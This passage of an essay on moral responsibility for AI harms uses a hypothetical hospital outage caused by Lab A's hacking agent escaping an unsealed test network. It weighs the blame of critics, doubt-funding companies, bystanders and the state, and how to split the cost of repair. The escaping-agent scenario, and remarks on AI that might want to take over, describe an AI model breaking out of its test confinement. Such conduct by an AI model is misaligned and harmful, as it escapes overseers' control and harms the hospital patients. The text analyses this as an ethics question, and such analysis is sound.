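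His warnings can also increase his contribution. People who worry about AI may join or fund a company because its founder worries too, and their talent and money help it move faster. If he asked rivals to stop while planning to compete with them, they have a reason to distrust the next person who proposes a pause. Only a good justification for building would lower his share of responsibility, and he would need one whether or not he had warned anyone.

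Suppose the university researcher had joined Lab A six months before the outage. If she had taken charge of the network check and insisted on it, she would have done more good there than with her article. If she had instead trained the agent to break into networks and left the check to others, she would be more to blame than a colleague who had never thought about escapes, because her article shows that she had thought about them.

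## Whether critics who ridicule warnings share the blame

The columnist who made fun of the researcher's article can share the blame for the four deaths only because of what his column led other people to believe or do, since he didn't build Lab A's agent, pay for it or start the test. But people who play down a danger differ a great deal, and most do nothing wrong.

### Four kinds of critic

Any of four people might have told the public not to worry about escaping agents.

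| Critic | Response to the researcher's article |
|---|---|
| Sceptic who argues | "Labs run these tests on sealed networks, and none has reported an escape" |
| Critic who mocks | "Next week the professor will warn us about her toaster" |
| Paid producer of doubt | The sceptic's exact words, paid for by a lab that has an unpublished report of open connections |
| Official who reassures | "The health ministry confirms that hospitals have nothing to fear" |

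The researcher can answer the sceptic by pointing to a network that isn't sealed, if she knows of one, but she can't answer the joke about the toaster. The person paid to produce doubt hides evidence that would refute him, and the official's authority may lead people to drop their precautions the same day.

A critic can also mix argument and mockery. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned a meeting of central bankers that new financial products might be making a disaster more likely. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called the premise "slightly Luddite", but he also gave reasons that Rajan could reply to. Summers therefore belongs with the sceptics, even though the financial crisis three years later supported much of Rajan's warning.

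### How ridicule could contribute to harm

A joke can lower a warner's credibility among people who have never read her. It can also discourage others from speaking. In "Jeer Pressure" (2000), the psychologists Leslie Janes and James Olson showed students a video of one person ridiculing another. These students conformed more to other people's opinions and were more afraid of failing than students who saw someone make fun of himself or saw no ridicule at all. A junior engineer at Lab A who read the column might decide not to bring up the network check at the next meeting, and the lab might then put off the check.

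The effect of ridicule may not last, though. In March 2023 people laughed in the White House briefing room when a reporter read out Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die. Two months later the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, and in November governments held a summit on AI safety.

Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's board, has suggested that ridicule could matter when a company is deciding whether to pause. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. In the October 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host asked what would make Anthropic halt development. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. The harder case is an AI that might be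 able to take over the world and might want to. He thought the decision would then turn on the likely reaction to a pause. The world might take the announcement seriously and regulate, other companies might stop too, or people might say, "Let's laugh at them and continue the race."

If he is right, people who make a serious warning look ridiculous could help keep a dangerous project going. But other parts of the interview suggest that ridicule matters less than competition. Karnofsky expects that most rivals would welcome Anthropic's departure because it would improve their chances of winning, and they would keep racing even if nobody ridiculed the warnings. He also says that he constantly tells people how terrifying the situation is, with little apparent effect.

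A company could also use the prospect of ridicule as an excuse, since nobody can check how people would react until someone tries. Any blame the critics deserve doesn't reduce the company's own.

### How sure a critic has to be

Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. In "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

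The same reasoning applies to the columnist. Suppose it costs a lab $30,000 to check its connections before a test, and an outage costs the hospitals $60 million. Even if we ignore the deaths, the check is worth its cost when the chance of an outage is above 1 in 2,000. The columnist needs good grounds for thinking the chance is lower than that before calling the check a waste of money. Being 95% sure that nothing will happen isn't enough, because it leaves a 1 in 20 chance of an outage, which is 100 times the threshold.

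Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already answered that anyone who reports a probability must still accept that the figure is right. Jeffrey's suggestion is good advice for a sceptic, who can write that he puts the danger at one in a thousand. It doesn't help a critic who only mocks, because he gives no probability and readers will usually take his joke to mean that the danger is close to zero.

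Heather Douglas developed Rudner's argument in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She holds that scientists, like everyone else, have a duty not to be reckless or negligent about the foreseeable results of their mistakes, including mistaken claims. She adds that the harm of being wrong can raise the amount of evidence we ask for but can't itself count as evidence. So a critic who finds an argument about extinction weak doesn't have to pretend otherwise just because the stakes are high.

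Rudner's argument from inductive risk is a stronger reason against flat reassurance than against publishing objections. Publishing an objection is different from telling people to drop their precautions, because others can examine the objection and correct it, which makes everyone less likely to be wrong. If the argument ruled out objections too, almost no one could question a prediction of catastrophe, because hardly anyone could be sure enough to risk eight billion lives.

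### Complicity in other people's errors

Boult (2024), in *Epistemic Complicity*, extends Lepora and Goodin's theory from wrongful acts to wrongful ways of forming beliefs. On his account, a person is complicit in someone else's bad thinking only if three things are true:

- They contribute to it voluntarily.
- They know that they are contributing, or are to blame for not knowing.
- They know that it is wrong or harmful, or are to blame for not knowing.

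Boult's main example is Carl, a newscaster who writes monologues designed to divide the country because division brings in viewers and money. Carl believes little of what he says. His viewers want the truth about politics and he doesn't share that goal, so Kutz's theory can't easily explain his complicity. Boult's theory can, because Carl knows he is encouraging people to think badly. He is to blame for lying and, to some degree, for his viewers' careless beliefs.

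Unlike Carl, the columnist sincerely thinks the researcher is wrong. He is complicit only if he should have realised that he was encouraging people to dismiss a serious warning without looking at it. If he never opened her article, he probably should have realised this.

For the columnist to be complicit, someone else must also have failed in some way. A nurse who trusts her newspaper about computer networks hasn't necessarily been careless. If the column misled her, the columnist wronged her directly and isn't an accomplice to anything she did. The leader of Lab A's test team, by contrast, had the job of checking the network, and a joke in a newspaper was no reason to skip the check. If the column encouraged him to skip it, the columnist could be complicit in his failure.

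Boult also considers a campaign in which 10,000 people spread false claims about vaccines, and which would have succeeded with one person fewer. He suggests that each person can still count as a cause, for instance because each could reasonably have expected that their contribution might be essential. So a critic can't escape blame by pointing out that hundreds of others ridiculed the warning too, though his contribution may be as small as a single bean in Glover's story of the bandits.

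### Companies that paid for doubt

The tobacco industry's campaign is the best-documented case of companies paying to spread doubt. Kayser-Bril recounts that the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the scientific findings directly. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, telling readers that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research.

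Yet in February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published studies for his employer and reported that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. A 1969 memo from the same company included the line "doubt is our product". In 2006 US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the main cigarette companies had defrauded the public for decades.

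The evidence about oil companies is similar. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) studied 187 documents in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications*. About 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12% of the company's newspaper advertorials did so, while 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone and accuses the researchers of choosing documents selectively. In 1995, scientific advisers to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on emissions, drafted a paper that found the main contrarian theories unconvincing. The coalition removed that part before distributing the paper.

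In *Is misinformation about the climate criminally negligent* (The Conversation, 2014), the philosopher Lawrence Torcello argued that funding organised climate denial should count as criminal negligence, because the funders are paying for uncertainty and can foresee that the public will respond less well to the danger. He distinguished this from voicing an unpopular belief, which he would protect. According to Pongiglione and Martini (2022), he has since gone further and called disinformation financed by companies in effect "a crime against humanity".

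"Negligence" seems too mild a word for what Torcello describes. A company that misleads people about a danger its own scientists have reported is reckless. Torcello wrote in *L'Aquila earthquake scientists freed but political lessons remain*, published in The Conversation, that the campaigns over lead, asbestos and tobacco showed "a reckless disregard for public safety". A crime of negligence might also cover sincere amateurs who haven't read enough, and courts would have to decide what a reasonable person should believe about disputed science. Fraud is a safer charge because prosecutors have to prove that the speakers knew their claims were false or didn't care whether they were true.

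Lab A would be acting like the cigarette companies if it had a report of open connections and paid a think tank to call escaping agents science fiction, but a columnist who made the same claim without having seen the report would not.

### The officials and scientists of L'Aquila

A swarm of small earthquakes began around the Italian city of L'Aquila in October 2008, and more than a hundred tremors shook the area in March 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician and amateur seismologist, said his radon gas measurements showed a large earthquake was coming. Geologists rejected his method as unsound.

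On 30 March Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, telephoned a regional official. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes the call from the trial documents. Bertolaso complained that the regional office had announced there would be no more shocks, and said nobody should say that about earthquakes. He then told her he was sending the country's best scientists to "shut up any imbecile" and calm people down. He said they would explain that small tremors release energy, so "there will never be the big one". He called the scientists' meeting a "media move". *California Seismologist Testifies against Scientists in Italy Quake Manslaughter Trial*, in Scientific American, reports that he later told prosecutors he had wanted to put some order into contradictory information, not to play down the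 risk.

The scientists met for an hour the next evening. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist acting as chairman, added that a big earthquake would hit L'Aquila sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning.

The public heard a different message from Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, in a television interview that was recorded before the meeting and aired after it. He said that the scientific community saw no danger because the tremors were discharging energy, and that people would do better to drink a glass of Montepulciano than to worry. *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* reports that at least two television stations and a newspaper presented his remarks as the scientists' own.

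Early on 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that 29 of them had stayed indoors because of the reassurance.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The judge found that they had assessed the risk superficially, ignored the poor state of the buildings, and should have corrected misleading statements to the public. They were not charged with failing to predict the earthquake.

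In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) explains that the judges accepted that official reassurance had kept some victims indoors, but blamed only De Bernardinis for it. They held that experts should be judged by the science of their time, not by vaguely written legal duties. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that they cleared De Bernardinis over 16 of the 29 deaths, but not the other 13, and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and the reduced sentence in 2015. Bertolaso was tried separately and acquitted in 2016.

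The courts had good reason to treat De Bernardinis differently. He claimed the support of a scientific meeting that hadn't yet taken place, and he was speaking to people who were deciding where to sleep. Etienne and Palermo note that officials in countries such as Italy have sometimes played down dangers and risked little themselves by being wrong.

The scientists are harder to judge. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist, told Cartlidge that 99 swarms out of 100 don't lead to a major earthquake, but that a swarm is still an important warning sign. Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019) argues that the public dismissed the risk because the scientists never explicitly rejected what the politicians had said. They had five days to do so. Any of them who had heard the interview and understood how people would take it had a moral duty to correct it. That duty doesn't make silence a crime. Torcello also thinks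 scientists must correct public misinformation, but he wouldn't criminalise poor communication, because that would discourage them from speaking to the public at all.

The officials' eagerness to silence Giuliani seems to have contributed to the disaster too. They were right that his radon readings didn't show that an earthquake was coming that week, but they also told people that L'Aquila was safe, which didn't follow. Similarly, proving that a warner's date for superintelligence is baseless doesn't show that labs are testing their hacking agents safely.

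### Why some people doubt the warnings about AI

Many critics of today's AI warnings have reasons that deserve an answer. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made the same claims in a 2014 book, and he objects that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best. In his view, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose technology is too clever for the rest of us to understand, and now believes it.

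Ball is right that people who can train a language model aren't automatically good at forecasting the end of civilisation. But neither the origin nor the age of a claim determines whether it is true. A warning from 2014 about systems that didn't exist yet may be more urgent once they do. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are strong evidence for the university researcher's warning, but much weaker evidence for extinction.

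In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They also think people can keep control of advanced AI by ordinary means such as auditing and monitoring.

Critics can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still support restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor want better reporting of incidents and stronger defences. Kayser-Bril wants politicians to deal with harms that AI already causes, and complains that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it. Newport doubts that AI agents could become superintelligent, but he wants companies to stop building ones that can hack, a policy that would have saved nine hospitals' records if Lab A had followed it.

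The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), recommend deliberately laughing at inflated claims about AI, which they call "ridicule as praxis". Ridicule can be a fair answer to a rich company's advertising, since the company can easily reply and its customers may need encouragement to doubt its claims. It is riskier when the target is a lone researcher or a worried employee, who may stop talking.

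### Reasons not to blame critics

Without critics, false alarms would do more damage. In 1990 Iben Browning, a business consultant, predicted a serious earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, in early December. A panel of scientists rejected the prediction in October, but many people had already taken it seriously. Schools closed and people bought insurance and emergency supplies, but no earthquake came. Earlier and louder criticism would have helped, and a few jokes might have too. If critics had to fear blame for dismissing the rare warning that came true, they would be less likely to challenge false ones.

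A critic who studies the evidence carefully but reaches the wrong conclusion has done nothing wrong, even if people die. Critics who didn't study the evidence, such as those who ridiculed an article after reading only its headline, can't use this defense.

Another defence is that listeners decide for themselves. This defence is stronger when the listeners could have checked what the critic told them. The people of L'Aquila couldn't assess a swarm of tremors on their own, but Lab A's managers could have inspected their network in an afternoon, so they can hardly blame a newspaper for their failure to do it.

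Hindsight is another reason for caution. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each outcome had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance. Those he had told that the British won gave it about 57%. After an outage, a warning about escaping agents will also look more obviously right than it did when it appeared. To judge the columnist fairly, we have to ask what he could have known when he wrote.

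### Judging the columnist

Four questions help to decide how much blame a critic deserves:

1. What did he know about the danger, or what could he easily have found out?
2. Who was likely to listen to him, and could they check what he said?
3. Did he change what anyone did?
4. Did he correct himself when better evidence appeared?

The third question decides whether he shares the blame for the outage itself. The others concern how badly he behaved, whatever happened afterwards.

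Suppose the columnist had no secret evidence of danger, but also hadn't read the researcher's article, which was free online and would have taken him ten minutes. That makes him negligent, but much less culpable than a cigarette company that hid its own findings. Most of his readers had no agents to test or network to check, so they could do little harm by believing him. But the legislature was considering the bill on outside inspections that year, and he knew that politicians read his column.

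Whether the columnist contributed to the deaths depends on facts an investigator could look for. Lab A's team skipped the check to stay on schedule. If nobody on the team had seen the column, and the bill would have lapsed anyway, he shares none of the blame for the outage, even if he disliked the researcher or hoped Lab A would win. He would still have been careless with a serious warning, much as Lab B was careless with its network. If several legislators dropped their support for the bill after reading the column, and it would otherwise have passed in time, he shares the blame. His share would be small, because the legislators had staff to study the question, and Lab A had a duty to check its network with or without a law.

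Suppose that six months before the outage, the researcher sent him a report of an agent that had reached a live server at another company. If he read it and printed the toaster joke again, he was worse than negligent, because he knew the danger might be real. If he instead told his readers he had been wrong, he did most of what anyone could ask of him and may have helped the bill. After the outage, even if his column changed nothing, he owes the researcher an apology in the newspaper where he mocked her.

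## What bystanders owe, and how to divide the duty to prevent and repair

Far more people ignored the researcher's article than made fun of it. Most of them couldn't have done anything about Lab A's network, but a few could have, and many more may have to help pay to prevent the next outage.

### The public, the users and the state

Three parties stood by before the outage. A retired bus driver had never used a chatbot or heard of agent testing. A graphic designer paid Lab A $20 a month for its assistant. The legislature could have passed the inspection bill but let it lapse.

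The bus driver had no connection with Lab A. The designer paid it $240 a year, which made her a small funder. If Lab A takes in $10 billion a year, her share is about one part in 42 million. She also knew nothing about the lab's tests, so for most purposes she is a bystander, even though she is a customer.

Calling the state a bystander is much harder to justify. If a child is drowning at a beach, a swimmer who notices is a bystander but the lifeguard on duty isn't, even though neither of them put the child in danger. Like the lifeguard, a government has taken on the job of protecting people, and it collects taxes to do it. It also forbids the bus driver to break into Lab A and inspect the network himself, so if the government doesn't inspect it, outsiders usually can't.

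In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) takes this view of states that tolerate sweatshops. She blames them for failing to enforce labour standards, and finds no excuse for American governments that fail to do so. But she accepts that some poor countries are severely constrained, because they need the investment and collect too little tax to pay inspectors. Similarly, a small country that hosts no AI labs could plead that it had no power over Lab A, but the country where Lab A runs its tests could not.

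### When an omission is blameworthy

In "Active and Passive Euthanasia" (1975), the philosopher James Rachels challenged the view that letting harm happen is always less bad than causing it. He described two men who each stand to inherit a fortune if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones only let the boy die, yet he seems no better than Smith.

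Rachels's story shows that an omission can be as bad as an act. It doesn't show that omissions usually are, because Jones wanted the boy dead and hardly any bystander to AI wants anyone to be hurt. An ordinary bystander is to blame for an omission if three things are true:

- They knew about the danger, or should have known.
- They could have done something that had a real chance of helping.
- They could have done it at an acceptable cost to themselves.

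German criminal law uses similar conditions. It punishes people who fail to help in an accident or emergency when help is necessary and they could reasonably be expected to give it, particularly if they could do so without serious danger to themselves.

Suppose a telephone engineer who has read the researcher's article comes to Lab A to repair a line. She notices that a machine labelled "sealed test network" has a working internet connection. Telling someone would take her a minute. If she says nothing because it isn't her job, she deserves some blame for the outage, though less than the test leader, whose job it was. The bus driver deserves none, because he didn't know about the danger and had no reason to.

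What someone should have known depends on their position. Nobody expects a graphic designer to read papers on agent testing before she pays for an assistant, but a legislator on the technology committee has staff to read them for her. Ability is also more than the power to prevent a harm alone. No single legislator could have passed the inspection bill, but each could have voted for it and asked others to. (Virginia Held's point about the subway passengers, that strangers can be to blame for not organising themselves, applies here too.)

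People often overestimate the burden of helping. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied 93 surveillance recordings of public disputes, in which 417 bystanders intervened and 636 did not, and found that those who intervened faced little risk. Writing to a legislator about AI is even safer. The main burden is time, which everyone could also spend on other good causes.

### "There were other people there"

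The best-known research on bystanders began after a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York in 1964 and newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had watched without helping. Later researchers have questioned that account, but it led two psychologists to ask whether the witnesses might have failed to help because there were so many of them.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom that carried only one voice at a time. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to choke and beg for help. His voice and all the others were recordings, so each student was really alone. The researchers varied how many other people the student thought were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

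| Bystanders, counting the student | Students who reported it before the seizure ended | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one bystander would report it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from the study. If *n* bystanders decide independently and each has a probability *P* of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. With five bystanders, that is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%. Each student was much less likely to help when others seemed to be listening, but because there were more potential helpers, the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure was about the same, though he would have waited longer. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a victim with one bystander had about a 50% chance of having got help, while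 a victim with five had no chance.

The students who stayed in their rooms were worried. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought the students were still trying to decide what to do. The students said the presence of other people hadn't affected them, but across the groups it clearly had. The groups were small, with only 13 students in the largest-audience condition, but many later experiments have found the same effect.

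Evidence from real emergencies is more hopeful. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?* (2020), analysed surveillance video of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for instance by calming an aggressor, pulling someone away or comforting a victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each extra bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%. The videos came from city centres full of bars and restaurants, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

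The two studies don't contradict each other, because Philpot and colleagues measured whether the victim got help, not whether each person became less willing to help in a crowd. Victims usually got help even though, by the study's averages, about three-quarters of the bystanders did nothing.

The presence of others is sometimes a good excuse for not helping, as when a passer-by sees two people already holding an aggressor back. It is a poor excuse for someone who only assumes that another person is helping, as the students in the experiment could have done. Darley and Latané's results explain why decent people hesitate, and this may soften our judgement of them, but most of the students who thought they were alone managed to act.

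The public's position on AI is closer to the intercom than to the street, because the designer can't see whether inspectors are visiting Lab A or whether anyone else has written to the legislature. "Someone else will do it" is also a weaker excuse here, since one student could get help for a man having a seizure, but one letter won't pass a bill. If a task needs thousands of people, knowing that a few others are already doing it is no reason to stay out.

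### Jaspers on four kinds of guilt

In 1945 the Allies put up posters in occupied Germany that showed a concentration camp and called the reader guilty. Schaap (2001), in *Guilty Subjects and Political Responsibility*, recounts that many Germans responded indignantly that they hadn't known and couldn't have done anything anyway.

The philosopher Karl Jaspers, whom the Nazis had forced out of his university post, answered both the posters and the excuses in lectures published as *The Question of German Guilt*. He thought people were confusing four things.

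| Kind of guilt | What a person has it for | Who may judge it | An example from the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Breaking a clear law | A court | A manager who forged a safety certificate |
| Political | Being a citizen of a state that did wrong | After a war, the victor | Taxpayers, if the state owes the families money because it failed to inspect |
| Moral | One's own conduct, including going along and looking away | One's conscience, and close friends | A legislator who missed the vote to avoid annoying a donor |
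| Metaphysical | Failing in solidarity with another human being, even when nothing would have helped | God alone | A nurse on the ward who did all she could and still feels she should have saved them |

Criminal guilt leads to punishment, and political guilt leads to reparations or a loss of power. Moral guilt should lead to remorse and a change in how one lives, and metaphysical guilt should lead to humility.

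Political guilt is the most useful of these ideas for AI, but its name is the most misleading, because it is a liability. It falls even on citizens who opposed what their government did. If a court orders the state to compensate the patients' families, the bus driver pays a few pence of it through his taxes, but that doesn't make him a worse person. Jaspers held that only individuals, not a whole people, can be criminally or morally guilty.

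Jaspers also held that only someone who is close to a person and shares their situation may judge them morally, which is too strict. The patients' families aren't friends of the test leader, and they have every right to say that he behaved badly. His rule is better advice for critics who want to know what their neighbours secretly felt.

### "Where all are guilty, nobody is"

Hannah Arendt, a former student of Jaspers, drew a sharper line between guilt and responsibility. In "Collective Responsibility", her reply to a paper by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she recalled that the cry "We are all guilty" had sounded noble in Germany after the war but had helped to clear the people who really were guilty. "Where all are guilty, nobody is," she wrote. She held that people can be liable for things they didn't do, but guilty only of their own acts.

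Arendt and Jaspers agreed that citizens can owe reparations without deserving blame. They disagreed, as Schaap explains, about whether guilt is useful in politics. Jaspers hoped that if ordinary Germans talked honestly about their own failures, the country would become fit for democracy. Arendt thought guilt turns into sentimentality once people display it in public. She also objected that a confession of collective guilt makes events look inevitable, because it draws attention away from the particular people who could have acted differently.

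Her remark is right about the people she had in mind, who confess to things they didn't do. It is false as a general claim, since guilt doesn't shrink when more people share it. If a commentator writes after the outage that "we are all to blame for our hunger for technology", he risks nothing. Lab A's managers would welcome the statement, because it shifts blame away from the lab, which can be fined and asked why it skipped a check, to a general desire that can't be held to account.

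Her warning leaves a practical problem. Even if the designer and the bus driver aren't guilty of anything, the next outage is less likely if people like them do something. They need a reason to act that doesn't depend on having done wrong.

### Young's duties without blame

Young offers such a reason, and her main example is a shopper who buys a shirt that an underpaid woman sewed on the other side of the world. If the factory owner is breaking the law, he should be punished. But he says he is close to bankruptcy and will lose his customers if he raises wages. One American department store had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, so nobody can trace a particular shirt to a particular worker's hardship.

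Young uses the term structural injustice for cases where many people and companies, following accepted rules in pursuit of ordinary goals, together expose large groups of people to domination or deprivation. Under what she calls the liability model, we blame people whose acts caused a harm unless they have an excuse. Under her own social connection model, everyone who contributes to the unjust process has a duty to work with others to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. Young didn't want to replace the liability model. It is right to punish a sweatshop owner, but if his factory shuts, two more are likely to open.

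An AI race resembles this in some ways. Labs cut corners because their rivals do, investors reward the fastest lab, and customers buy the best product without asking how it was tested. All of them consider this normal. But the hospital case involves only three labs, and an investigator can trace the outage to a skipped check, so the labs and their large investors belong mainly under the liability model. Young's model better suits people like the designer, who helps sustain the race through the fees she pays but isn't to blame for it.

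In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), published after her death, Young gave four grounds for deciding who should do what:

- **Power** is how much influence someone has over the process.
- **Privilege** is how much they benefit from it, and so how easily they could give something up.
- **Interest** is how much they would gain from a change. Young includes victims here, since they often know best what needs changing.
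- **Collective ability** is whether they belong to an organisation that could act.

| Ground | The designer who uses Lab A's assistant | A voter | A legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Small. She can switch to Lab C | Small, except in close elections | Large. She can propose rules and question the labs |
| Privilege | She gets a useful tool cheaply | Varies | Status, a salary and staff |
| Interest | She might be a patient one day | The same | The same, and her voters' safety |
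| Collective ability | Large if her employer buys thousands of subscriptions | Large through a party, union or campaign | Large, since she already belongs to a body that makes law |
| A reasonable duty | Ask her employer to buy only from labs that allow outside inspection | Support a group that works for inspection, and count it when voting | Get the bill to a vote |

The designer can help most by influencing what her employer buys. Young notes that in 2003 Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards. A hospital group that buys AI for 40,000 employees could similarly demand an inspection report. Maeve McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* develops Young's theory and argues that individuals have a duty to take part in global civil society, such as campaigns and associations. That seems right for AI, because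 a person who only cancels her subscription achieves almost nothing.

Martha Nussbaum raised a strong objection to Young's reluctance to blame in her foreword to Young's book. She pointed out that if people have a duty today and ignore it, then by next year they have failed in a duty, and it is odd not to blame them for that. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes a similar objection to how Young's model treats voters. It treats the re-election of George W. Bush in 2004 as a vote to continue the Iraq war, and argues that the model leads us to play down the American people's culpability for that choice.

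Both objections are good, and the three conditions for blameworthy omissions show how far they apply. Nobody can join every campaign, so a voter who spends her evenings helping refugees and does nothing about AI hasn't failed in any duty. Someone who never does anything about any such problem is harder to defend. The legislator doesn't have the voter's freedom to choose. If she understood the inspection bill, could have brought it to a vote and chose to go home early instead, she is to blame in the ordinary sense.

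### Public concern and public action

Many people already say they want governments to act. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and only 9% preferred faster development. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults were more worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far.

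Polls of this kind don't show that most Americans knew about the danger and stood by. Answering a pollster takes little effort, and a person can want "rules for AI safety" without knowing that a particular bill exists. The polls also don't measure priorities. Someone may sincerely want inspections and still choose a candidate because of rent or healthcare.

Some people may do nothing because they think acting would be useless. In the Pew survey, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If they are right, their inability to help excuses them. But the belief can be self-fulfilling. A million people who each stay quiet because the others do are like the students in their separate rooms, who couldn't hear how anyone else was reacting. A published poll shows people what others think, so a voter who has read that four in five adults want safety rules can't reasonably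 say that nobody else cares.

The polls matter most for how we judge legislators. A legislator who ignored the bill can't claim that the public was against the whole idea. She might reply that support in a survey often shrinks once people hear what a law would cost. That is a fair reason to debate the bill, but it doesn't justify letting it lapse without debate.

### Principles from the climate debate

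Erik Persson and Maria Hedlund, two Swedish researchers, have asked how responsibility for steering AI should be divided among individuals, companies and governments. They set aside blame for past harm and borrow from the debate over climate change, where philosophers and diplomats have argued for decades about who should do what. They consider five principles:

- *Effectiveness* gives duties to those who would achieve the most.
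- *Equality* either gives everyone the same duty or aims at a more equal result.
- *Desert* gives more to those who have earned it by creating the problem.
- *Need* takes account of who is most vulnerable.
- *Ability* gives more to those with money, knowledge and power.

Duties are hard to assign by desert when the danger lies mostly in the future. Persson and Hedlund solve this by basing desert on the risks people create, so a lab can owe more before anyone has been hurt. They also argue that ability always matters, since nobody can have a duty to do what they can't, but that ability can change. If people without technical knowledge ought to have a say, others should help them learn.

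Arguments about who should pay for climate change usually rely on three narrower rules: those who contributed to the problem should pay, those who benefited from it should, or those who are able to should. The contributor rule faces two well-known difficulties. Many of the people who burned the coal are dead, and for much of the industrial age they didn't know it would warm the planet, though the oil companies that later funded efforts to cast doubt on climate science can't claim ignorance. Neither difficulty does much to excuse AI builders, because the companies still exist, most of their founders are alive, and several have publicly warned of the danger themselves.

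### Splitting a fund of 100 units

Suppose the three labs' country sets up a fund of 100 units to inspect test networks and help hospitals defend themselves. The figures below are invented, but they reflect the following reasons. Labs A and B create most of the risk because they ran unchecked tests. Lab C also trains hacking agents, but carefully. The investors pressed for speed, and the state left testing unregulated. Users gain the most because millions of them save time worth far more than they pay. The state is most able to pay because it can tax and borrow, while Lab B is short of cash.

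| Party | Contributors pay | Beneficiaries pay | The able pay | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 30 | 8 | 15 | 34 |
| Lab B | 30 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Lab C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Investors | 15 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Users | 5 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| State | 15 | 10 | 45 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The rules differ most for the users, who pay 5 units under the contribution rule and 40 under the benefit rule. It seems unfair to charge the designer's fellow users more than Labs A and B combined just because they found a product helpful. The benefit rule makes more sense for investors, whose profits were higher because the labs saved money on safety.

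If ability decides, the state pays nearly half. This raises the money quickly, but the bus driver then helps pay for a danger that Labs A and B created. It also gives the labs no reason to be careful. Lab B could cut its bill from 30 towards Lab C's 5 by checking its connections under the contributor rule, but under the ability rule it would pay 5 whatever it did.

The contributor rule is therefore the best place to start, but it fails when a contributor can't pay. The mixed rule in the last column deals with that in three steps:

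1. Everyone is charged according to the risk they contributed.
2. Nobody has to pay more than they can afford. Lab B can afford only 9 of its 30 units, which leaves 21 to find.
3. Those who made money from AI cover the gap in proportion to their gains. Lab A, Lab C and the investors gained 8, 4 and 30, so they pay an extra 4, 2 and 15.

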